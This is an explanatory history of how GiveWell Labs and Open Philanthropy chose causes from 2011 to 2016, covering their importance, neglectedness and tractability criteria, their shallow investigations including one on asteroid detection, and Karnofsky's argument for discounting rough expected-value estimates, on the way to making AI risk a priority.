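# How Open Philanthropy chose its causes and came to prioritise AI risk, 2012–2016

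## Who set out to choose causes by explicit criteria, and why?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a US philanthropic funder and adviser. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a side project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Foundations commonly start from a field their founders already care about, but the staff of GiveWell Labs tried to compare many fields before committing to any. They asked how much each field mattered, how much others were already doing about it, and how much a donor's money could achieve.

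One of the fields they examined was the risk that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, either because they pursue aims their makers did not intend or because people use them to do damage. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who led the project, declined to back the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that worked on this risk. In May 2016 he made the risk a major priority because, as Open Philanthropy later put it, it offered "an outstanding combination of importance, neglectedness, and tractability". The first decision concerned one organisation and the second a whole field, but Karnofsky's opinion of the risk also changed a good deal between them.

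### GiveWell's first method

GiveWell began with eight friends who worked in finance and wanted to know where to donate, but could find little public information about what charities did or whether it worked. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they asked private foundations for their findings and the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the eight, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and turned the search into a full-time project. They would study charities, recommend the best ones to ordinary donors and publish their reasoning.

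Until 2011, as Karnofsky explained in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012), GiveWell looked for the best existing organisations and directed unrestricted money to them, rather than designing a programme and finding charities to carry it out. It also wanted evidence strong enough for a donor to be reasonably confident that a gift would change lives at a good rate per dollar.

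In its first year, GiveWell invited applications from non-profits of many kinds. The convincing evidence was about interventions, such as insecticide-treated bednets, and few charities had data of their own that added much to it. So in 2008 and 2009 the staff reviewed the research on aid and drew up a list of priority programmes. By the end of 2011 they had two top charities, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which works against a disease caused by parasitic worms. After more than three years of intensive searching, Karnofsky did not expect to find any more soon.

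He gave several reasons. Only a handful of interventions, concentrated in global health and nutrition, had strong evidence behind them. Large funders often delivered these directly with governments, which left little room for independent charities to grow. Charities also seldom kept to one programme. When GiveWell asked a group what it would do with more unrestricted money, the group often listed several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred. Karnofsky had expected non-profits to set their own agendas and then look for backers, roughly as companies do. He concluded that funders set much of the agenda, and that they face no penalty for setting a bad one because they have no customers to lose. On that view, a funder's choice of what to work on matters a great deal, and GiveWell, with its passive method, had largely avoided making it.

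### GiveWell Labs and its donors

On 8 September 2011, Karnofsky said in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) that GiveWell would put about a quarter of its research time into giving opportunities of any form in any sector. Donors had committed at least $1 million in advance. GiveWell had previously recommended charities without knowing whether $1,000 or $1 million would follow, which limited it to groups that could use any amount well. With a known budget, it could fund a whole project.

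GiveWell also had to consider its larger donors, to whom it owed most of its influence. People who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund entire projects, and its existing research was little help with that. Karnofsky made this point four days later in *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), where he also weighed whether to leave the choice of sector open. He wrote that somebody new to giving cannot tell where the best opportunities are, and that the choice of sector might affect the result more than anything else. Good sectors also become less promising over time. He guessed that medical research for poor countries had offered far better opportunities before the Gates Foundation arrived. On the other hand, it is hard to apply the same principles to very different projects without becoming arbitrary, and specialists build up contacts and a memory of past failures that a generalist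 lacks. Karnofsky hoped to get round the generalist's disadvantage by being a "low-touch" funder, who finds people with ideas and no money and otherwise leaves them alone, but he gave up that hope over the next two years of work.

Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna founded in 2011, made large-scale giving possible. Tuna had been a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* and explored options for the foundation much like a reporting assignment, interviewing hundreds of people. Most of them told the couple to focus on their passions. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that this advice "didn't get us very far", because they wanted to have the largest effect, in whatever field that might be. Tuna had come across GiveWell in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and met Karnofsky through a mutual friend. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011 and that December announced, in *Guest post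 from Cari Tuna*, gifts of $500,000 and $250,000 to GiveWell's two top charities.

Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces GiveWell Labs to GiveWell's meeting with the couple, but Karnofsky's 2011 announcement named no donors and gave GiveWell's own reasons for the project. By June 2012, GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, while remaining separate legal entities, each with full control of its own money (Karnofsky, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, 2012). The donors' openness made the exercise possible, since comparing causes would have been pointless if they had already settled on one.

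### The diagnosis of May 2012

Karnofsky made the case for the new approach in "Strategic cause selection", a post on GiveWell's blog dated 2 May 2012. He saw most major foundations as working in three steps. They choose broad areas, or "causes", such as US education or the environment. Their staff then talk to people in the field and write a strategy. Finally, they find grantees, work with them and evaluate them. He thought the second and third steps were sensible and likely to give reasonable results. But he described the first as "almost entirely 'from the heart'", with no systematic review of the alternatives, and he guessed that this step would account for most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does.

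Karnofsky called this diagnosis a working hypothesis. He based the claim about how foundations choose on GiveWell's general picture of the sector, and illustrated it with a conversation with Paul Brest of the Hewlett Foundation, a funder of GiveWell. The claim about variation was a guess, as nobody had measured the good done per dollar across unrelated fields. GiveWell's history gave the guess some support, because its proven, cheap interventions had clustered heavily in one sector. But Karnofsky suspected that health and nutrition are simply easier to measure than other fields, in which case the clustering may reflect where the data are good rather than where the best giving is.

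What foundations worked on was easier to establish. For a survey that Karnofsky published six days later as *What Large-Scale Philanthropy Focuses On Today* (2012), a volunteer and Good Ventures went through the websites of the 100 largest independent US foundations, 82 of which were informative enough to use. GiveWell also sorted about $20 billion of grants from 2009 and 2010 into its own categories. Of the 82 foundations, 46 had a programme in US schooling, 42 worked on poverty in the United States, 30 on arts and culture, and 14 on climate change and energy. Three worked on other possible global catastrophes, two of them on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats, and that category received 0.1% of the grant money.

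GiveWell had tailored the categories to its own interests, grouping together much of the help for disadvantaged people and separating out whatever it found intriguing. Narrow categories look neglected almost automatically. The figure for catastrophes is more reliable than most, though, because that category covered every such threat except climate change and its total was still almost nothing.

Open Philanthropy came to use **global catastrophic risk** to mean a risk bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. In a June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger described outcomes ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards worldwide to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. His examples of such risks were a large asteroid, climate change that turns out worse than expected, and an engineered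 pathogen.

The first list of priority causes, which Karnofsky published on 9 May 2012 in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, consisted of catastrophic risks, global health and nutrition, scientific research, and "meta-research", his word for improving the incentives that academics work under. Preventing catastrophes seemed to him a natural subject for philanthropy because no other actor has a good reason to invest enough in it. Governments have some reason, but no interest group lobbies them to prepare. He worried that a funder could hardly tell success from failure when the event is so improbable. He mentioned the threats of climate change, nuclear proliferation and bioterrorism, but not AI.

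Karnofsky believed that no established philanthropist chose causes by listing the options and weighing potential impact against underinvestment, though he allowed that many had chosen well by less explicit means. In 2018, *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s "Giving in the Light of Reason" placed Open Philanthropy further outside the mainstream than almost any of some 86,000 American grantmaking foundations. But the first list of causes did not come from the criteria alone. Global health was at the top partly because GiveWell already knew it well. Animal welfare was low because the staff at the time were mainly interested in helping humans, a value they held before comparing causes.

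### From charity to project to cause

GiveWell started by looking for the best charities. GiveWell Labs at first looked for the best projects instead, since many organisations are too diverse to judge as a whole. A donor might want to fund one professor's research, for example, without funding the whole university. In May 2013 GiveWell announced that it had shifted its focus again, to causes. It defined a **cause** as a set of problems or opportunities where the people and organisations involved are likely to interact with each other, and where evaluating many of them requires knowledge of overlapping subjects. This definition mainly reflects how a funder works, grouping together whatever one well-informed person could sensibly judge.

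GiveWell's staff had been forced into the change by experience. In 2012 they tried to evaluate the Cochrane Collaboration, whose work they already knew very well, and found that they could not understand even the basics of its situation without a small survey of who else funded that kind of research. In less familiar fields, their opinion of a project changed sharply with each new piece of information. They also came to think that good projects often do not exist until a funder shows commitment, so a lack of ready proposals is weak evidence that a cause cannot use money. Showing that commitment might take several years in one field, unlike the low-touch giving of 2011. Nearly every major foundation was also organised around causes, which GiveWell counted in favour of the approach.

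The funder ended up specialising, as other foundations did, but it considered a wide range of causes first. It would spend about 20 hours on each of many causes and around three months on each of a few. Convenience also played a part here. GiveWell chose meta-research for its first deep study because its staff felt better prepared for it than for most subjects, and it expected such considerations to matter less as it learned more.

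### The people behind the judgements

Karnofsky wrote most of the documents in which the funder explained itself, and he led it for most of its first decade. He left in April 2024. Berger began as a research analyst at GiveWell, led the early cause investigations and is now chief executive. In Berger's 2014 post on catastrophic risks, Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI a substantially more promising cause than Berger did.

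Karnofsky came from finance, and Berger had studied philosophy and education policy. For technical judgement about AI they turned to two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, whom Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identified in 2015. Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was then a research scientist at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu. Steinhardt was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Both had gone with Karnofsky in 2013 to discuss strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

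### One funder, several names

GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project on 20 August 2014. GiveWell and its partner, Good Ventures, wanted a name that belonged to neither of them. GiveWell also wanted some distance between its evidence-backed charities and a project that was turning into "something extremely different", as Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014). "Open" meant open to many causes and open about the reasoning. At first the project was only a brand, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures.

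The Open Philanthropy Project became a separate organisation from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017), Karnofsky explained that GiveWell's reputation for seeking proof had confused people about what the Open Philanthropy Project was looking for, and that the project's more debatable grants might damage GiveWell's reputation. The organisation dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019.

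Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the main reason was that the organisation had begun to work with many donors, but outsiders still thought it was part of Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and it had become less open in some ways because publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert had not scaled well. A coefficient is a number that multiplies the quantity beside it.

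The events that matter most for the judgement on AI fall between 2011 and 2016:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | Tuna joins GiveWell's board |
| 8 September 2011 | GiveWell announces GiveWell Labs |
| 2–9 May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes the diagnosis, the survey of foundations and the first priority causes |
| 2012 | Karnofsky reviews the Singularity Institute and declines to back it |
| June 2012 | GiveWell and Good Ventures describe their partnership |
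| May 2013 | GiveWell adopts the cause as its unit of study and plans many brief investigations |
| September 2013 | GiveWell Labs decides to go on to "deep dives" into selected causes |
| June 2014 | Berger ranks the leading catastrophic risks, with AI a tentative third |
| 20 August 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project |
| October 2014 | Biosecurity and geoengineering lead the list of catastrophic risks; work on AI continues |
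| 2015 | Open Philanthropy publishes its shallow investigation of AI risk |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority |

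## What did the three criteria mean, and how did a shallow investigation apply them?

The funder gradually adopted importance, neglectedness and tractability as its standard terms. In its 2 May 2012 post on strategic cause selection, GiveWell instead described a good cause by four characteristics, none of them called tractability.

### Four marks of a good cause

GiveWell first looked for a large gap between the world as it is and a better world that somebody could describe, and used the size of the gap as a rough measure of how ambitious a cause was. In global health, the better world is one where nearly everybody has enough to eat and can get cheap, effective medical care. Much of the world already lives this way, so GiveWell knew that the goal was possible. It was less sure about goals such as ending cancer deaths.

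A good cause also had to be short of "constituents", meaning people who can bring about the change without philanthropy. Anyone who proposed a cause should be able to explain why the people in need cannot pay a business for help, press their government for it or get it from local donors. GiveWell thought that help for people with the least money and power often passed this test, as did public goods that take a long time to produce benefits, such as basic research.

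The remaining signs of a promising cause concerned other funders, and they could conflict. GiveWell wanted causes with few strong funders, but it also wanted the existing funders to be getting good results, since their success suggested that a newcomer could use money well too. It had heard of a philanthropist who avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities. GiveWell thought this was partly right, but it did not want to rule out a field just because a capable funder was already working there. It gave no rule for choosing between a field with few funders and one where many were already succeeding.

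Of the signs on the list, good results from existing funders came closest to evidence of tractability. But a field without funders has no such results, so this sign gave the least guidance about the neglected causes that GiveWell most wanted to find.

### The first list of priorities

A week later Karnofsky published his first priority causes. He had published his survey of large foundations the day before, and could use it to judge where other philanthropists were underinvesting.

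Climate change looked moderately popular in Karnofsky's survey, although work on it and on energy received only about 1% of the grant money. Three foundations worked on nuclear non-proliferation or biological threats, and the rest listed no programmes on other catastrophic risks on their websites. Some may have made an occasional grant under another heading, and the survey did not cover smaller foundations or individual donors. The survey is still good evidence that a new funder would have few large competitors.

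Scientific research had much more money, mostly from governments and universities. Karnofsky included it because a discovery can benefit the whole world for a long time, and because he suspected that few foundations were deliberately funding work that governments and universities pass over. On meta-research, he noted that two of the 82 foundations worked on open access to scholarship, but he knew of none making a concerted push to change academics' incentives, which give them little reason to replicate each other's studies. Underinvestment could therefore mean that a whole field had almost no money, or that a well-funded field left some work out.

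Karnofsky left out US schooling, perhaps the most popular cause in philanthropy. Many foundations had worked on it for years, yet progress in finding and spreading methods that work seemed slow. This was partly a judgement about tractability, made before GiveWell added the term to its framework. He also left out poverty in the United States because he believed a dollar did much more good in poorer countries.

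Karnofsky was "not at all confident" that these were the most promising causes. He had chosen them partly for what GiveWell could learn from them, and he was still willing to consider an outstanding opportunity in any field. GiveWell began its work on catastrophic risks other than climate change by advising Nick Beckstead, a researcher who later joined its staff, and a few volunteers from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Beckstead and the volunteers were collecting information on which organisations worked on these risks.

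### From three questions to three criteria

GiveWell Labs spent much of the following year trying to learn from established foundations. Karnofsky (2013) reported in *GiveWell Labs Update* that Good Ventures had committed $1 million to a project with the Gates Foundation, and that GiveWell's staff had sat in on most of Good Ventures' talks with large funders. They learned that foundation staff find projects mostly by networking intensively in their field. Karnofsky also concluded that GiveWell understood charities that deliver services but knew very little about how donors fund research or political advocacy. GiveWell's staff needed a quick way to learn the basics of many unfamiliar fields.

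In May 2013 GiveWell tentatively settled on three questions to ask of every cause: what is the problem, what are possible interventions, and who else is working on it? Staff would use the answers to look for a strong combination of humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", which meant that a cause received too little investment compared with others. This was the first of these frameworks to include tractability by name.

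Each question corresponds to a criterion, though not equally well. A description of the problem gives a funder most of what they need to judge importance, and a list of the people and funders already working on it does the same for neglectedness. A list of possible interventions is less useful for judging tractability, because it shows what a donor could fund but not how likely any of it is to succeed.

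By March 2014 the staff had built the criteria into their questions. Berger described the method that month to Katja Grace, then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and according to her notes the staff asked how important, tractable and crowded an issue was. It seemed intuitively right to Berger that these three things determine how much good a programme does, but he was not certain. He added that only importance was likely to have academic research on it, and that the staff learned mostly by talking to experts. Their views on tractability and crowdedness therefore depended heavily on whom they had spoken to.

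Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, defined all three criteria in May 2014, with political causes in mind:

- Importance meant how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large "victory" would bring, where a victory might be a change of policy or the defeat of a harmful change.
- Tractability meant the prospects of achieving such a victory over the short or long term.
- Crowdedness meant how much of the existing advocacy was pushing for similar goals, and whether it left gaps that a new funder might fill.

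On this definition, importance depends on the gains a funder could achieve as well as on how bad the problem is. Later that month, Karnofsky's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* used the cause of improving American democracy to illustrate the difference. Karnofsky thought federal politics "deeply dysfunctional" and could imagine enormous gains from repairing it, but he was unsure how much a successful reform would achieve, because earlier political reforms had not clearly done more good than harm. He admitted that the staff often knew little about possible reforms and then relied on the size of the problem and a rough intuition.

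The criteria also overlap. Judging what a large victory would be worth requires some idea of which victories are possible, which is partly a question of tractability. Tractability also depends on how crowded a cause is, because a new funder is more likely to bring about change where the existing work has obvious gaps. Karnofsky thought that the staff could distinguish enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant policy areas, but could say little beyond that. For tractability, they could identify causes with an unusual opportunity for change and causes that were stuck, and they put everything else in between.

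Criminal justice reform was Karnofsky's best example of an unusual opportunity. The United States had historically high rates of imprisonment, but crime was falling, state budgets were short of money, and some conservatives had begun to favour sending fewer people to prison. The humanitarian case for reform was much older, but Karnofsky counted the cause as tractable because he believed the chance of acting on it had recently improved and might stay good for several years. He tried not to give weight to whatever Congress was debating that month, because Open Philanthropy planned to stay in a field for years.

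Crowdedness was hard to define. Karnofsky distinguished between the attention an issue gets, the money interest groups spend on it and the money philanthropists spend on it. These measures give different answers for international labour mobility, which means letting more people move to richer countries to work. American immigration policy is heavily contested and has plenty of philanthropic and business involvement. But Karnofsky had found no other philanthropic funding for labour mobility as a way out of poverty, even though moving to a richer country can multiply a person's income several times.

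Uri Katz, a reader of GiveWell's blog, had raised a more basic objection to this criterion in October 2013. He argued that a field can have a lot of money and spend it badly, so the best organisations in a crowded field might still be short of funds. Berger replied, in the comments on GiveWell's September 2013 update, that an outsider can quickly find out how much others are spending but not how well they are spending it. Looking for underfunded causes was a place to start, and he accepted that GiveWell would probably miss some good opportunities in crowded fields as a result. He also pointed out that how crowded a cause looks depends on how a funder defines it. Many foundations worked on some aspect of criminal justice, but few supported the particular ideas GiveWell found interesting.

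Karnofsky explained that GiveWell's staff always had a working list of criteria and an overall sense of which causes were most promising, and that they revised each in the light of the other. This is a reasonable way to improve a rough method, but it partly fitted the criteria to causes the staff already liked. A favoured cause's good performance on the criteria is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the staff had settled the criteria in advance.

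The later standard wording, in Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, is broader because it has to cover fields outside politics. Importance now depends on how many individuals an issue affects, how deeply, and how much good a major breakthrough could do, such as raising incomes, improving health, reducing suffering or lowering the chance of a global catastrophe. Neglectedness replaced crowdedness, so a high mark is now good on all three criteria. Other things being equal, the funder prefers causes that get less attention from others, especially major philanthropists, and looks for large gaps in the work. A cause is tractable if a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. The funder looks for strength on "some combination" of the three, so a cause does not have to do well on all of them.

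| Version | Size of the problem | What others are doing | What a donor could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | A large gap between the world as it is and as it could be | Few constituents who could bring change by other means; few strong funders | No separate mark; good results from existing funders come closest |
| May 2013 | What is the problem? | Who else is working on it? | What are possible interventions? |
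| May 2014 | Importance: the benefit of a small, medium or large victory | Crowdedness: how much existing advocacy has similar goals | Tractability: the prospects of a victory |
| Later standard wording | Importance: how many individuals the issue affects, and how deeply | Neglectedness: how little attention and support it gets | Tractability: clear ways to contribute to significant progress |

### From shallow investigations to commitments

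The funder kept a long internal list of causes that its staff had come across in conversations, in reading and in other foundations' work. In choosing which of these to give a shallow investigation, the staff favoured causes that seemed likely to do well on the criteria, often because they suspected other philanthropists were neglecting them. In 2013 they also favoured causes they thought they could learn about easily. When a commenter, Peter Hurford, asked that December why GiveWell was giving no attention to "AI control", Karnofsky answered that the staff planned to look into it fairly soon, and that ease of learning partly set their priorities at this early stage. A cause's absence from the early investigations is therefore weak evidence of how important the staff thought it was.

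Some shallow investigations kept to the planned 20 hours, but others took much longer, especially the one on climate change, where staff needed a basic feel for a very large literature. Staff typically stopped after a fixed amount of time, even if they could have answered some questions better. They spoke to a few experts, read background material and published a short report organised under the three questions of May 2013, with a list of what they had not found out. They also published notes from many of the conversations.

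Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a shallow investigation of organisations that work on such risks in general, relied mainly on two conversations, with Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The staff called the process "rather cursory". They could say with some confidence who was working in the field. A few small organisations had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year, and the two largest had about $1.1 million each. But the staff did not know which interventions might work best, or how more money would translate into less risk.

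Staff used shallow investigations to decide what to study further. They looked for the information most likely to change their minds per hour of research, and accepted that some of the questions that matter for choosing between causes would stay open. Berger led this work at first and hoped to finish about one investigation a month. GiveWell had published ten by September 2013. By March 2014 it had 19, mostly on catastrophic risks and US policy (GiveWell 2014).

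Occasionally an outsider did the work. Before Beckstead joined its staff, GiveWell paid him to study whether better disaster shelters would help humanity recover from a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) reported that he was fairly pessimistic about what a philanthropist could achieve in this area.

Causes that looked especially promising went on to a medium-depth investigation of about three months. The staff held many more conversations, reviewed the academic literature and sometimes made a small grant to see what opportunities existed. They wanted a representative picture of who worked on an issue, who paid for it and what the main debates were. They then decided provisionally whether the field was likely to offer enough good grants to justify looking for a specialist to run a programme in it.

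GiveWell had planned to hand this stage to contractors, such as experts in the field or consulting firms, but by September 2013 it had not found suitable ones and its own full-time staff had done all the work. GiveWell had finished only two medium-depth investigations by March 2014. Good Ventures gave GiveWell $675,000 in November 2013 to hire research consultants for subjects including geoengineering, criminal justice reform and malaria.

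The next stage was the "deep dive", an investigation thorough enough to lead to major grants. Ideally, a programme officer would run it, working full-time on one cause and getting to know its people, organisations and literature. GiveWell had no generalist to spare and nobody it was ready to hire. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, proposed several ways to start without a programme officer. GiveWell could hire possible programme officers as consultants, pay several people to work out a strategy together, or make exploratory grants of around $100,000 to small organisations and academics.

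Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, a fraction of one per cent of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime. GiveWell was much shorter on staff time than on money, so Karnofsky was willing to make these grants without the deep investigation GiveWell had previously always required. He expected many to lead nowhere, and reserved the right to stop following any grant if the staff weren't learning enough from it.

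In September 2013 GiveWell named seven candidates for a deep dive: labour mobility, geoengineering research, criminal justice reform, factory farming, open science, malaria control, and the history and journalism of philanthropy. Causes did not have to pass through every earlier stage. GiveWell had done no formal shallow or medium-depth investigation of malaria control, but listed it because of its earlier research on bednets. Over the following months the staff did most of their deeper work on criminal justice and labour mobility.

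The last step was to commit to a cause. Under GiveWell's working definition in March 2014, this meant that at least one staff member would spend a substantial part of their time on the cause for several years, and the funder would be ready to give $5 million to $30 million a year. GiveWell expected to commit to no more than three causes in US policy and three in catastrophic risks that year.

By March 2015, Open Philanthropy had dropped the idea of committing up front to a very small number of causes. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* explained that it instead kept a longer list of priorities and looked for a strong opportunity to make a grant or hire somebody in any of them. The staff had shifted most of their energy from investigating causes to making grants and hiring, and had not yet written up many of their finished investigations. The published reports from this period are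 therefore an incomplete guide to what the staff knew when they chose causes.

### A worked example: near-Earth asteroids

One of the first investigations covered asteroid detection. GiveWell (2013) published it in March, two months before announcing the three questions, but the report already follows them. The staff chose the subject because a large impact could conceivably endanger the survival of humanity, and because scientists can measure this risk unusually well. They limited themselves to detection because advocates maintained that engineers could use existing technology to build a device to deflect an asteroid, and because early warning would also help people evacuate an area.

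**What is the problem?** According to NASA, astronomers had already found all the near-Earth asteroids about 10 kilometres or more across, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. The impact of an asteroid 1 kilometre or more across could also have global effects. NASA estimated that there were 981 of these, of which astronomers had found 911 (93%). None of the 911 threatens the Earth in the next few centuries. GiveWell had not checked these claims in detail, but thought the estimate was probably sound because it came from a fairly simple sampling procedure, much like estimating a population from a poll.

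GiveWell then looked at expected deaths, which are the deaths from each size of impact multiplied by the yearly chance of that impact, added up over all sizes. Giant impacts are extremely rare, but they would kill so many people that they account for most of the total. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated 91 expected deaths a year worldwide, down from more than 1,000 before the large surveys. The estimate fell because astronomers had learned that the objects they found would miss. Detection does not change an asteroid's course, but it improves our estimate of the risk, as Newberry (2021) pointed out in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*

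The estimate of 91 deaths a year was probably already too high in 2013. It assumed that astronomers had found only 85% of the largest asteroids, and Alan Harris, the scientist whose calculations the Council had used, gave a figure of 64 in a 2012 talk. But a count of yearly deaths leaves out what later generations would lose if civilisation collapsed, which is a large part of the reason for caring about global catastrophes.

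**What are possible interventions?** The B612 Foundation, a non-profit, was raising $450 million for a space telescope called Sentinel. It hoped to find 90% of asteroids larger than 140 metres, big enough to make a crater, within six and a half years of launch. No private group had ever sent a spacecraft into deep space. A philanthropist could also lobby a government to pay for a telescope, but GiveWell did not know what lobbying would cost or how likely it was to succeed.

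In a footnote to the investigation, GiveWell quoted, but did not adopt, a rough estimate of value for money from a journalist's account of Harris's talk. The estimate was that spending about a billion dollars on further surveys over 16 years would reduce expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. That comes to about $2 million for each death avoided, assuming 31 fewer deaths in each of the 16 years. Harris considered this expensive as insurance and thought the real value of the surveys was scientific.

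**Who else is working on it?** In 1998 the US Congress set a goal of finding 90% of the asteroids larger than 1 kilometre within ten years, and NASA reached it a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a second goal, to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres by 2020. The National Research Council estimated that NASA would need $50 million a year to reach that goal even by 2030, and it was getting about $20 million. Still, GiveWell thought politicians were paying attention to the subject. In February 2013 a meteor injured many people in Russia on the same day that a 45-metre asteroid passed close to the Earth, and a congressional committee announced a hearing.

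The report ends with questions for further study and gives asteroids no rating on any criterion. Berger gave a verdict in June 2014, when he compared the catastrophic risks that GiveWell had looked at. He used the National Research Council's estimates of the yearly chance of an impact, which were 1 in 100 million for an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs and 1 in 700,000 for a "possible global catastrophe". The second estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 7,000 over a century. Astronomers had already tracked 93% of the objects that could cause such a catastrophe and found that none would hit the Earth, which left 7% of the risk, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. Berger thought the true figure was probably lower still. Comets might add a similar amount, and they are much harder to detect.

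Asteroids did badly on importance. Berger judged them more tractable than other catastrophic risks, which fits the surveys' record. He also judged them more crowded, because of attention from NASA and the B612 Foundation.

That last judgement is open to question. No foundation in the 2012 survey had worked on asteroids, and NASA's search cost about $20 million a year. In the same post, Berger treated protection against pandemics and biological weapons as uncrowded, although the US government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, because foundations gave it little and their money might influence how the government spent its own. A donor who lobbied Congress for a new telescope would be using the same kind of influence. The case against asteroids therefore depended mainly on how little risk was left. Berger guessed that the chance of extreme harm from the risks he preferred might be 1%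 or more over the next 50 to 100 years. That is roughly a thousand times the remaining risk from asteroids, but it was a guess about events without precedent and, unlike the asteroid estimate, could not be tested by surveying the sky.

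## Why were the criteria weighed by judgement and not multiplied into a score?

GiveWell Labs and Open Philanthropy rated causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability, then made an overall judgement rather than multiplying the ratings. Others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have defined the three criteria so that their product is the good done by each extra dollar. Karnofsky had explained much of his reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011), a post he wrote three weeks before he announced GiveWell Labs.

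### Discounting rough estimates

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Karnofsky was arguing against donors who calculated expected value from a formula full of guesses and gave wherever the result was highest. These donors admitted that their estimates were rough, but said the estimates needed no correction because they were as likely to be too low as too high. GiveWell had also met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best. They reasoned that humanity's survival is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would outweigh every other use of the money.

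Karnofsky objected that this method ignores how much anybody knows. If a person could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, the method would seem to favour the research. It also gives charities a reason to say little about their work, because the details might show that they achieve less than they should in theory.

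He wanted donors to start from a **prior**, the statistical term for what they would expect before seeing any estimate. His simplest example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers from users' reviews. Its formula adds the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars out of 5, to each beer's own reviews. A beer with a single five-star review scores about 3.8 as a result, while a beer with a hundred of them scores about 4.9.

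An estimate of what a charity achieves has no number of reviews attached, so Karnofsky measured its reliability by the likely size of its error. Dario Amodei, who later advised Open Philanthropy on AI, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the errors in an estimate follow another. The best judgement is then an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

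adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

With a prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted estimate is the original estimate divided by (1 + error variance). Karnofsky considered rough estimates, whose error has a standard deviation as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001. The second estimate is a hundred times larger than the first, but its adjusted value is about a hundred times smaller.

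This was his answer to a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Even someone who is 99.99% sure that the threat is empty still multiplies the claimed harm by 0.0001, so a large enough threat will always outweigh the $10. For a claimed harm of 1,000 units, this leaves an expected harm of 0.1 units, a hundred times as much as Karnofsky's adjustment does.

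GiveWell's staff also had a practical reason to distrust such figures. They had examined one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid and found major problems in it, as GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports.

### How much the prior decides

Karnofsky's result holds only if the error grows with the claim and the prior is narrow. The table applies the same formula to other cases, always with a prior mean of 0.

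| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Standard deviation of the prior | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

A large claim holds up if the evidence for it is precise, as in the fourth row, or if the donor already believed that actions vary enormously in value, as in the last two. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 1, an action worth 1,000 is practically impossible. Anyone who starts with that prior has almost ruled out, before looking at the evidence, that a donor could help prevent a catastrophe.

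Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, raised a version of this objection in the comments on the post. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution was the right shape for cases like the mugging. Karnofsky replied that he thought these distributions were a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

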